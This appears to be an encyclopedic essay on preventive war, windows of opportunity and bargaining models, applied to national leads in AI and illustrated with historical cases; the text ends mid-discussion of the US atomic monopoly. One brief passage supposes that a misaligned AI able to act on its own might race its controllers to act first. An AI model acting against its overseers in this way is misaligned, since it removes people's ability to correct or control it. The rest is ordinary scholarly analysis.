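# Preventive War, Closing Windows of Opportunity and AI Capability Leads

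## What preventive war means and what an AI lead is

A preventive war is one that a state starts to avert an expected decline in its relative power, when no enemy attack is imminent. Scholars have used the idea to explain wars from Sparta's against Athens to Japan's against the United States. The idea now also appears in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), where developers gain and lose ground on one another within months.

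Suppose that one country's best AI systems are eight months ahead of a rival's. Officials in the leading country expect the rival to catch up within two years, and they expect AI to change what armies, spies and hackers can do. For now they can press demands, sabotage the rival's data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them, all from a position of strength. In two years they may not be able to, so they have to decide whether to act while they are ahead. If the rival's officials come to think that the gap will widen until they can never close it, they too have a reason to attack before that happens.

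### Prevention, preemption and motive

Jack Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) defines the term narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Leaders who reason this way see a rival rising and fear that they will have less bargaining leverage, that the rival may demand more as it grows, and that war may come anyway on worse terms. They conclude that war is "better now than later". The main issue is power, and the specific dispute between the two countries is secondary.

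This definition requires the response to be military. Levy names covert action, arms building, alliances and economic revitalisation as other ways to forestall decline, and excludes them from the term. A ban on chip exports or a crash research programme is therefore not preventive war, even if its purpose is the same. Secret sabotage of a data centre would be covert action, although sabotage that burned the building down would be hard to distinguish from a small military strike. The definition also requires the shift in power to be military, so a lead in commercial AI counts only so far as leaders expect it to turn into military strength.

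Other scholars define preventive war more broadly. Levy cites Jonathan Renshon, who counts any action to forestall a grave threat to national security, such as a loss of status, and Paul Schroeder, who counts wars to rescue an international order that seems about to break down. Under Renshon's definition, a state that attacked to avoid the humiliation of losing an AI race would be waging preventive war. Levy objects that such definitions cover too many different things and make it harder to establish what caused a given war.

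A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is imminent and wants the advantage of moving first. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive. Its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq was not about to attack and Israel worried about what it could do years later. The difference lies in what the attacker wants, and according to Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), it holds at any scale of violence, from a surgical strike to all-out war. A preemptor would often prefer peace but sees no choice, while a state that acts preventively wants the war now, although it may try to provoke the other side into starting it. In 1914, German leaders wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly out of concern for opinion at home and in Britain.

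An AI race could blur the line between preventive war and preemption. Levy notes that the less time a state has to correct its decline by other means, the closer its situation comes to preemption and the stronger its incentive to use force. A government that expects a rival's new AI system to give the rival superior weapons in ten years has time to rearm or find allies. If it expects this in six months, it has little time, and its officials might sincerely describe a preventive attack as a response to an imminent threat.

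Levy also distinguishes preventive war from the preventive motive. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy because most wars have several causes and the label "preventive war" confuses the cause with the result. He knows of no case in which the motive alone was enough to cause a war. When he does use the label, he means a preventive strategy or a war whose primary cause was the preventive motive. The motive depends on what the attacker's leaders believed, whether or not the target meant them harm. A state that attacks for gain may claim afterwards that it had to stop a dangerous rival, so identifying its motive requires evidence of what its leaders thought as well as what the state did.

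### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

Much of the vocabulary for the timing of such wars comes from Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A window of opportunity is a period in which a side can still act from an advantage that it expects to lose. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a side expects to be exposed to a stronger rival. A single shift in power can give a country the first and then the second. In the example above, the leading country has its window of opportunity during the two years before the rival draws level. If the rival then pulls ahead, a window of vulnerability follows.

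Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), argues that windows lead to war by several routes, of which attack is the most direct. Leaders who expect a war later may prefer to fight it now. They may also rush to settle disputes before their power wanes, and make diplomatic mistakes in their haste. Or they may give up on diplomacy because they doubt that a rising state will keep its promises once it is stronger. This last difficulty is known as the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Formal models of bargaining have made it the central explanation of preventive war.

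Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that "arguably" stemmed from windows or from false perceptions of windows. False perceptions are a large part of his theory. In *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), his lecture notes for an MIT course, he writes that windows are often perceived but rarely real. Leaders who wrongly believe that their advantage is about to vanish will behave just as they would if it were. So even a good measurement of the AI gap might not settle how dangerous it is, because a government could attack over a gap that was never going to close, or one that did not matter.

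The size of a window also depends on how easy conquest is. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, gives arithmetic for surprise attacks that also applies to slower shifts in power. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, a swing from a 2-to-1 advantage to a 1-to-2 disadvantage changes little, since neither side can overrun the other at either point. If 1.5 to 1 is enough, the same swing takes a state from being able to conquer its rival to being vulnerable to conquest by it. A lead in AI would then be most dangerous where the technology helps attackers, for example by finding and disabling an enemy's forces, and much less dangerous where it mainly helps defenders hold out.

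Van Evera argues that secrecy delays each state's reaction to the other's military build-up, which opens windows that prompt reactions would have prevented.

### Which side attacks

The declining side is the party whose relative power is expected to fall, and the rising side is the one whose relative power is expected to grow. Theories of war agree that such shifts are dangerous but disagree about which side starts the fighting. In A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory (1958), the danger peaks when a challenger dissatisfied with the international order catches up with the dominant state, and the challenger, still the weaker of the two, is the likelier aggressor. Levy grants that a rapid rise may give the challenger more reason to fight, but thinks the effect of a narrowing gap on the stronger state matters more. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), likewise looks for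 the conditions under which decline leads to conflict, and argues against the view that rising states start most wars. A rising state gains by waiting, which is a difficulty for Organski's theory. Van Evera, following Robert Gilpin, suggests that it might not wait because growing power leads states to demand more status and a wider sphere of influence, which others resist. Levy treats the behaviour of rising states as a neglected question, and asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 instead of buying time until its army was ready.

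### What an AI lead is

An AI lead is the time, usually given in months, that the nearest rival needs to reach the current level of the most capable AI developer or country. It does not directly measure power. A six-month lead may hardly matter when systems improve slowly, but when they improve fast, the leader's systems can have very different abilities from the rival's.

A company's lead also differs from a country's lead. Levy treats preventive war as a strategy of states. A company whose lead is shrinking cannot go to war, but it can release products sooner, invest more or press its government for help. Its lead becomes relevant to preventive war when its own government regards it as a national asset or a foreign government regards it as a national threat.

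Three further terms describe what leaders might fear at the end of the AI race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. A decisive strategic advantage is a position that lets one actor get the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep doing so. An actor might reach superintelligence without gaining this advantage if rivals also had superintelligence or could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

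These distinctions matter because the military value of a lead may grow in jumps. Levy writes that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they carry a rival across an important military threshold, and the clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. He adds that statistics on armies, economies and populations miss many such jumps. These statistics would not capture Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway, which alarmed Japan before the war of 1904, or a breakthrough in AI. It is uncertain whether AGI would be such a threshold, since it might arrive gradually and spread quickly. A decisive strategic advantage would be one almost by definition, and it would leave the losing side no chance to recover.

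### Leader and follower

The leader is the holder of the AI lead, and the follower is the rival behind it. Each might attack, for a different reason.

A leader that attacks is trying to keep a shrinking lead. In this familiar case from the literature, a stronger state acts while it can still win, before a weaker one catches up. A follower may also attack, to stop the leader from getting too far ahead to catch. Even a follower that is improving quickly can be the declining side, because decline here means losing relative strength. Levy observes that a state whose capabilities are growing can have an incentive for preventive action if its adversary's are growing faster.

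Starting a war is harder for the follower than for the leader. Levy's work suggests that weaker states rarely take preventive action against stronger ones because they are likely to lose, though he names Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. There are therefore fewer precedents for an attack by a follower than for one by a leader. But a follower that had nuclear weapons, or that needed only to destroy a few buildings, would not have to win a war in the ordinary sense.

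Levy allows that two rivals can each believe they are declining relative to the other, whereas earlier writers, including Van Evera, held that only one side has a preventive incentive. One side may misjudge the trend, or the two may measure power differently, as when a global power fears for its worldwide position while a regional power fears for its own neighbourhood. With AI, officials in the leading country might be alarmed that the rival's models were catching up, while officials in the rival country were alarmed that the leader's advantage in computing power was growing.

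The contest could also involve a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system could act on its own, it and the people trying to control it might each have reasons to act sooner rather than later.

### What the argument for attacking needs

States often decline without going to war. Britain did not fight the United States when it lost its lead at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union, or later China, from building nuclear weapons. Levy's 1987 article ties the strength of the preventive motive to a state's expectations about how fast it will decline militarily, how inferior it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win now with acceptable losses. His later essay adds the effect of a limited strike and the alternatives to force. For AI, these factors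 can be reduced to four questions, and the case for attacking needs a yes to each.

1. Is the shift large, fast and foreseen? A large and permanent shift gives more reason to attack than a small or passing one. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gains to be temporary, which Levy calls the critical factor in its choice of appeasement. Speed counts twice: leaders unsure how far a rival will rise take its speed as a clue, and a fast rise leaves less time for other remedies. Foresight is easy to overlook. Nobody can launch a preventive war against a breakthrough that nobody saw coming.

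2. Can force stop it? For a limited strike, Levy asks how likely it is to set the rival back and how long the rival would need to rebuild. If the answer is a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. AI raises the further problem of what there is to destroy, since part of a country's capability lies in software and in people's knowledge.

3. Is the cost bearable? Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". The cost includes retaliation, the reaction of third states, and damage to support at home and to the international order. Politicians also tend to discount distant dangers, because they pay for a war now and can leave the price of delay to their successors. Pulling the other way, psychological research finds that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and a leader watching an advantage disappear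 is facing a loss.

4. Is no bargain or cheaper remedy available? Allies, rearmament and economic renewal all weaken the case for war. Israel's incentive to attack Egypt before 1956 was stronger because it had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States. Levy expects allies to be harder to find in a world of two great powers than in a world of several, so a two-country AI race would be the worse arrangement on this count. Much also turns on what the rival is likely to do with its strength. A state that expects a stronger neighbour to leave it alone has little reason to attack, and a state that expects war or extortion will want guarantees, which the rising side may be unable to give.

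## Formal models of why a shrinking advantage can lead to war

A declining state wants guarantees from a rising one, but these are hard to give because no higher authority can enforce them. Since the 1990s, political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out when this problem leads to war. Their models treat war as a failure of bargaining, so the first step is to explain why bargaining would fail.

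### Why war between rational states is a puzzle

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. On average, A would get 0.48 from fighting and B 0.32. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both sides at least as well off as war would. Political scientists call this span the bargaining range. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), calls the failure to settle within it the "inefficiency puzzle" of war.

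James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offered three reasons why states might fight. In Powell's summary, the first is that states may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff, so one offers too little and the other fights. The second is that the prize may be impossible to divide, and the third is that the states may face the commitment problem.

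Powell accepts only private information and commitment problems as separate explanations for war. He argues that two sides could still bargain over an indivisible prize by holding a lottery with the same odds as a war. Each would have the same chance of getting the prize and would avoid the losses from fighting, but the loser of the lottery would have no reason to accept the result. A decisive strategic advantage from AI looks like a prize that nobody can share. On Powell's reasoning, there would still be terms that both rivals preferred to war, and the difficulty would be making both of them keep to those terms afterwards.

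He also doubts that private information explains every war. In the standard models, a state that knew its rival's strength would always make whatever concessions were needed to avoid war. Yet Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain that Hitler wanted things it would not concede. By the same logic, better intelligence about a rival's AI programme might prevent some attacks and prompt others.

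### The promise that the rising side cannot make

The commitment problem arises when power shifts over time. A state that is weak now but growing wants to avoid war, and it can offer its rival enough concessions to keep the peace because both sides avoid the losses of fighting. If the concessions must be large, the rising state has to spread them over several years, during which it becomes stronger. Once strong, it can demand better terms and will want to stop making concessions. The rival foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if both governments foresee all of these steps and the rising one sincerely intends to keep its promise.

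Powell turns this reasoning into a formula. A rising side, 1, and a declining side, 2, share a benefit worth 1 in every period. B is the total value of all present and future benefits. Both sides weight the next period by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each side can expect to secure by fighting in period t, after subtracting the cost of war.

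The declining side keeps the peace only if it expects at least M₂(t) from doing so. The rising side can give up the whole of today's benefit, which is 1. It can also promise a share of later benefits, but by the next period it will be able to secure M₁(t+1) by force, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. The largest believable offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If M₂(t) is larger than that, the declining side attacks. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition:

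δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side of the inequality is how much the rising party's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value that the two parties save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when the growth in a single period exceeds the surplus.

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) proved a general version of this condition for games in which circumstances change from round to round, partly by chance. He also showed that the condition never holds when circumstances stay the same. A constant lead, in AI or anything else, would therefore give neither side this reason to attack, however large the lead.

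Fearon's model of preventive war, which Powell restates, shows how large a shift in power must be to cause war. The rising side's chance of winning goes up once, by an amount Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of all benefits. If both sides care nearly as much about the future as about the present, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half of them, no rise is enough, because the rise would have to exceed 100 points. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than half.

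Preemptive attack follows the same rule. When striking first is an advantage, a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power towards the rival. Suppose a state wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its rival does, and war destroys a share d of what they are fighting over. War follows once 2f(1 − d) > d. This fits Levy's observation that prevention gradually becomes preemption as time runs short.

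Some concessions themselves shift power, such as giving up strategic territory. In a later model (1996), Fearon found that these need not cause war if each one changes the military balance only slightly. The rising state then asks for a little at a time, and its rival never does better by fighting. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as handing over a mountain pass, changes the balance sharply. If war destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, Powell calculates that this change must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. Letting a rival buy advanced AI chips could be a concession of this sort. The danger of war would depend on whether the chips improved the rival's systems slightly or enough to cross a military threshold.

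Powell describes another route to war that needs no shift in power. If a state must pay for strong forces in every period to deter its rival, it may prefer to fight once and end the expense. President Dwight Eisenhower raised this concern in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would "drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. A country that could keep its AI lead only through permanent emergency spending would face a similar choice.

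In another of Powell's models, the faction in power rejects a settlement that would benefit the country as a whole, because winning a war would improve its chances of staying in office. Its incentive to fight is stronger when victory is likely, the losses from war are small and control of the state is valuable.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a prize worth 1 is at stake in each of two periods, today and tomorrow, and both sides value the periods equally. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.8. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2 and settles who gets the prize in both periods. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to the declining side.

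If the two sides stay at peace, the declining side gets at most the entire prize today, worth 1, plus whatever it can get tomorrow. Let p be its chance of winning a war tomorrow. That war would be worth p − 0.2 to the declining side and 0.8 − p to the rising side. If the rising side sets tomorrow's terms, it will offer p − 0.2, just enough to prevent a war. If the declining side sets them, it will offer its rival 0.8 − p and keep p + 0.2.

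| Declining side's chance of winning tomorrow (p) | Peace at best, rising side sets tomorrow's terms | Peace at best, declining side sets tomorrow's terms | War today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The declining side fights when p is below 0.6 if the rising side sets tomorrow's terms, but only when p is below 0.2 if it sets them itself. Powell's condition gives the lower figure. The rising side's power grows by 0.6 − p, which exceeds the surplus of 0.4 (the two costs of war added together) only when p is below 0.2. His condition therefore identifies the cases in which war occurs no matter who sets the terms. When p is between 0.2 and 0.6, the outcome depends on bargaining strength. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 leads to war if the rising side can dictate tomorrow's settlement, and to peace if the declining side can.

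Leaders may also be unsure whether the shift will happen. Suppose the rising side sets the terms, and p falls to 0.3 if its AI programme succeeds but stays at 0.8 if the programme fails. The declining side then fights if it thinks the programme has more than a 40% chance of succeeding.

The argument so far applies to a leader whose rival is catching up. A follower starts out weaker, and if its chance of winning today is only 0.4, war is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.6 to it. The leader can offer that much out of today's prize, so the follower has no reason to attack, however far behind it expects to fall.

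The result changes if tomorrow matters much more than today. Suppose today's prize is worth 1 and tomorrow's is worth 10, because it stands for a lasting advantage. War now is worth 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 to the follower, minus the cost of war. If the leader sets the terms, peace is worth at most 1 today plus 10p tomorrow, minus the same cost, where p is the follower's chance of winning a war tomorrow. The follower therefore attacks if it expects its chance of winning to drop from 0.4 to below 0.34. Even giving up all of today's prize would not compensate it for that lasting loss, so a belief that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage could make even a weak state willing to fight.

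### An attack that may fail or end in disaster

The example assumes that an attack is certain to stop the shift in power, which is doubtful for an attack on an AI programme. When p is 0.3 and the rising side sets the terms, peace is worth 1.1 to the declining side and war 1.4. Suppose instead that the attack stops the shift only with probability q. If it fails, the declining side still gets 0.6 from fighting today (0.8 minus the cost of 0.2), but it must accept 0.1 tomorrow, for a total of 0.7.

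The attack is worth 1.4q + 0.7(1 − q), where q is the chance that it stops the rival. This exceeds 1.1, the value of keeping the peace, only if q is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. At even odds, the declining side does better to keep the peace, although it would attack if success were certain.

The attack could also lead to a disaster such as nuclear escalation. If q is 0.8, the attack is worth 1.26 before counting this risk, 0.16 more than peace. Let r be the probability of the disaster and L the loss it would cause. Attacking is worse than peace once r × L exceeds 0.16. If the loss would equal the prize in both periods together (L = 2), this happens when r is above 8%. If the loss would be 100 times today's prize, it happens when r is above 0.16%, or about one in 600.

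Past strikes on weapons programmes give some idea of q, but r and L are much harder to estimate. The same calculation can also favour attack. For example, officials who believed that the rival's AI project might end in catastrophe would subtract that risk from the value of peace.

### Why the two sides might bargain over power itself

In the models discussed so far, the two sides negotiate over the prize and take the shift in power as given. Thomas Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side does not agree to gain less power. States can limit their fleets, withdraw troops from a border or abandon a weapons programme.

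Chadefaux begins with a two-period model much like the worked example. If both sides value tomorrow as much as today, war follows when the rising side's chance of winning more than doubles. That chance starts at 0.2 in the example, so the threshold is 0.4, which again means a p of 0.6. He then lets the two sides bargain over the resources that determine who would win. In this version, war never occurs, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

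The rising side could agree to hold its chance of winning at 0.4 instead of letting it reach 0.7. The declining side would then get the whole prize today and 0.4 tomorrow, for a total of 1.4, the same as it could get from war. The rising side would get 0.6 tomorrow, compared with 0.2 from fighting.

Chadefaux gives several examples of such bargains. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, involved destroying 15 finished and 11 unfinished ships. In 1951 France and West Germany, with other European states, placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that neither could secretly prepare for war. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases leave no trace, because states that expect a hostile reaction hold back without negotiating.

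This objection changes the question from whether power is shifting to whether the rising side can limit the shift in a way its rival can trust. Published proposals for reassuring a rival in an AI race are attempts at such a bargain. Chadefaux lists conditions that make these bargains difficult, and most of them apply to AI.

States cannot hand over knowledge, training or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because these assets produce power mainly in combination with material ones, so a state can offset them by giving up more equipment. For AI, this suggests that limits on chips and data centres could stand in for limits on know-how, though they would work less well if better algorithms let a country do more with the chips it kept.

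Capabilities may also be impossible to trade in small amounts, as with a first nuclear weapon. The rising side must then choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that it endangers itself. Negotiators would face this choice if AGI arrived in a single step, but they could agree on intermediate limits if it arrived gradually.

Bargains that limit a source of power are also costly when it is a source of wealth. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A government asked to hold back AI systems that would benefit its industry and hospitals as well as its army would have the same reason to refuse.

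In this last situation, patience affects the outcome. A rising state that cares little about the future will not give up much today, even though it would recover the loss later. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pairing might be a declining autocracy, which can think long term, and a rising democracy. China and the United States would fit this description if China feared that the United States was pulling away in AI. If the United States feared that China was catching up, the roles would be reversed and the danger would be smaller. But Chadefaux warns that nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future, so this remains a conjecture.

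Other countries make a bargain harder to reach, because a state that gives up power to satisfy one rival becomes weaker against all its other rivals. The more rivals it has, the more it loses by conceding. In this respect, a race between two countries would be easier to settle than a race among several, although Levy expects allies to be scarcer in a world of two great powers.

Domestic politics can also make agreements hard to reach and keep. Many in Japan's army and right-wing parties regarded the naval limits that Prime Minister Hamaguchi signed in 1930 as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a popular agreement may not survive a change of government, so a rival has reason to doubt from the start that it will last.

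### When the rising side chooses to arm

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), also treat the shift as the rising side's choice, made by deciding to build up its military power. In their model, if the other side can see that decision, the threat of preventive war is enough to keep the peace. A state will not start a build-up that it knows would bring an attack, and a build-up too small to be worth a war goes ahead unopposed. War therefore requires uncertainty as well as a large shift.

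In the worked example, suppose that arming would cut the declining side's chance of winning tomorrow from 0.8 to 0.3. If the rising side arms openly, it gets a war worth 0.2 to it. If it does not arm and sets the terms in both periods, it gets 0.6, so it prefers not to arm. If it could arm in secret, it would get 0.2 today and 0.9 tomorrow, or 1.1 in total before the expense of arming. The declining side knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes when its rival has not armed.

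For AI, both this and Van Evera's point that secrecy opens windows direct attention to what governments can observe. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a developer can keep an unreleased model's abilities secret, and even the people who built the model may not know its military uses. An attack in an AI race might therefore be more likely to follow a mistaken guess about a hidden project than an accurate measurement of an open one.

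The argument applies only to shifts that the rising side controls. A follower may catch up partly because ideas spread through published research and departing employees, and threats cannot deter a process that the follower's government did not choose and could not stop.

### Slow shifts that last

Powell's condition compares the bargaining surplus with the shift in power in a single period. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts can also lead to war if they continue for long enough.

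Powell's condition can apply to a shift in power spread over ten years. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war grows from 0.2 to 0.6, at four percentage points a year, and war would destroy a fifth of all benefits. In Fearon's model of a one-time shift, the shift would have to exceed 25 points to cause war, far more than the change in any single year. But the rising side can hand over at most ten years' worth of benefits while it grows, and the declining side would be weaker in every year after that. If both sides discount the future by less than about 2.8% a year, the declining side does better to attack at the start.

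A lead that closed by only a month or two each year could therefore still result in war. But a slow shift leaves more time for remedies short of war, which the model omits, and gives leaders more chances to correct a mistaken forecast.

### Whether fighting removes the problem

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that an explanation of war should also account for how wars end. If a state fights because it cannot trust its rival's future promises, the fighting must remove that distrust. Destroying the rival would do so, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. In those wars, both sides could have fought on but reached a settlement that they had been unable to reach before.

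Their own model treats war as a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. Every battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one side to collapse, and a side that attacks while the other holds back gains an advantage. They find that a large, rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war. Peace fails because both sides want to settle quickly, so neither can credibly threaten to fight long enough to punish a surprise attack. Fighting makes these threats more credible by reducing what is left to gain by continuing, and at certain points the two sides can make peace. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the entire prize before the war.

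In an AI race, the objection applies most directly to limited strikes. A government that bombed a rival's data centres but left its engineers and chip supply intact would face the same rising competitor within a few years, and the rival would have more reason to be hostile. This corresponds to a low q in the worked example. A strike would remove the commitment problem only if it changed the rival's long-term prospects or led to limits the rival had previously refused.

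### How often the conditions hold

In these models, whether a shrinking advantage leads to war depends on the size of the shift relative to the cost of war, how much states value the future, how visible the build-up is, the chance of success, and whether an agreement can limit power. The models also rule out some simple arguments, such as the claim that a large lead is dangerous in itself. Game models of the AI race add other factors, such as how much safety developers sacrifice for speed.

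Powell thought that shifts in military power caused by differences in economic growth were probably too small to produce war in this way, though he conceded that plausible numbers for such simple models are extremely hard to find. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he adds that a state whose economy suffers can partly compensate by spending a larger share of its resources on arms, which would reduce the shift in power. He calls the practical importance of the mechanism "an open question".

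The strongest statistical support that Powell reports comes from American state legislatures, where a rapid shift in power is easy to identify because a few seats can move control from one party to another. Parties that expect to lose control are more likely to limit what their successors can do, for instance by letting the governor veto individual budget items. He cautions that this evidence provides little insight into settings without strong institutions, and relations between states are such a setting.

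AI might shift the balance of power further and faster than economic growth does. That depends on how quickly rivals catch up and on how much a better AI system changes the outcome of a war, and the models take both as given.

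## Historical cases of states that saw a window closing

The models assume that governments know how fast power is shifting and what losses a war would bring, but real governments had to guess. In the six cases below, leaders believed that their position would worsen with time. For each case, this section describes what shift they feared, how sure they were of it, what they chose, and what the choice achieved. The worried state was the stronger one in every case except Japan in 1941, which is therefore the main precedent for an attack by a follower.

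### Germany in 1914

Russia lost a war to Japan in 1905 and came close to revolution at home, but its economy then grew quickly and its government spent heavily on the army. A programme adopted in 1914 would have added almost half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. French loans paid for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border faster. These changes threatened Germany's war plan, in which the army would defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia had finished mobilising, and then turn east. Levy points out that German generals expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come. But they feared that by 1917 they would no longer be able to beat Russia and France together.

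Before the First World War, German leaders were confident that the military balance was shifting toward Russia, and even about when this would happen, because Russia's armament plans were widely known. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign minister, later recalled that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about an early war, since Russia would finish arming in two or three years. German leaders knew much less about how Russia would use its new strength.

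In July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia whatever Russia did. By early August it was at war with Russia, France and Britain. Historians still dispute how much the fear of Russia mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war and had ambitions of conquest. Copeland also thinks they brought the war about on purpose, but out of fear of decline. Others think the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger war. Still others think governments in several capitals blundered into it. The diary of the chancellor's aide Kurt Riezler is an important source for his gloom about Russia, but some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote the July entries. Bethmann Hollweg conceded in 1918 that the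 war had been a preventive war "in a certain sense".

Fear of Russia therefore led German leaders either to choose war or to accept a high risk of war in a crisis that began over something else. A shrinking AI lead could have only the second effect. Officials who would not start a war over AI might still be less willing to back down in a dispute over Taiwan.

Van Evera adds that German leaders misread their own window. They believed that attackers had a great advantage, so they feared that a stronger Russia could overrun them. Trench warfare then showed how well defenders could hold out. If Germany had waited until 1917, it might have been much safer than its generals supposed.

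Germany defeated Russia and imposed harsh peace terms on it in March 1918. Eight months later it lost the war to France, Britain and the United States. The war had stopped the shift in power that Germany feared, but it had also created a larger coalition against Germany.

### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan's reserves would last about two years in peacetime and less in war.

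Japan also faced a deadline because of American shipbuilding. Congress had voted in 1940 for an enormous expansion of the navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to have about 70% of the American fleet's strength at the end of 1941, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Levy contrasts Japan's worry about resources and an economy it could not match with Germany's worry in 1914 about the size of an enemy army on a given date. American steel output was more than ten times Japan's.

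Japan's leaders were nearly certain of their decline, since they could calculate when the oil would run out, but they were far less sure of winning a war. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and wait for the Americans to tire and negotiate. The alternative on offer was to withdraw from Indochina and China, which the army refused to consider.

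In Copeland's account, which Levy endorses, restrictive trade policies during the Depression convinced Japanese leaders that they would lose access to resources, and they went to war as the lesser of two evils. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) cites Scott Sagan's argument that, contrary to the usual view, the decision was rational, because war can be the better choice even at poor odds if peace looks bad enough. The formal models allow for this when a follower expects a large and lasting loss.

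Japan captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies within months of attacking Pearl Harbor. By August 1945 it had lost its empire and its fleet, and had surrendered unconditionally, though it was allowed to keep its emperor. Japan's planners had hoped the United States would settle, but the attack made a compromise politically impossible.

American officials had intended the oil embargo to restrain Japan without a war. Instead, it meant that after a certain date the Japanese navy could no longer fight, for lack of fuel. Limits on AI chip sales put a follower under the same kind of pressure, but less of it, because it keeps the chips it already has and can go on building its own. A cutoff that stopped a follower's AI programme altogether would be closer to the oil embargo.

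### The United States and its atomic monopoly, 1945–54

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the closest historical match to a country losing a lead in a powerful technology. American officials knew the monopoly would end, had the means to attack first, and left a long record of their discussions.

American officials were sure that the Soviet Union would end their nuclear monopoly, but they were wrong about when. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb test. The test came that August. Officials then feared a Soviet arsenal large enough to devastate American cities. In 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of strategy for President Harry Truman, warned that the Soviet Union could launch a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years.

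*NSC 68* called the day when the Soviets would reach 200 bombs a "critical date". It assumed that 40 to 60% of the Soviet bombs sent would land on target, so a stockpile of 200 would put about 100 on American targets. In the terms of this literature, that date marked the end of America's window of opportunity and the start of a window of vulnerability.

#### Who wanted to attack

The idea of using the atomic monopoly before it vanished had prominent supporters. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's files, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who reasoned that a preventive war should be fought against Stalin, as one should have been against Hitler. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of striking first against a threatening enemy became widespread in American military planning. Leaders often hinted at the idea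 rather than stating it, because it violated the national ideal of never striking the first blow.

In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the US navy secretary, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

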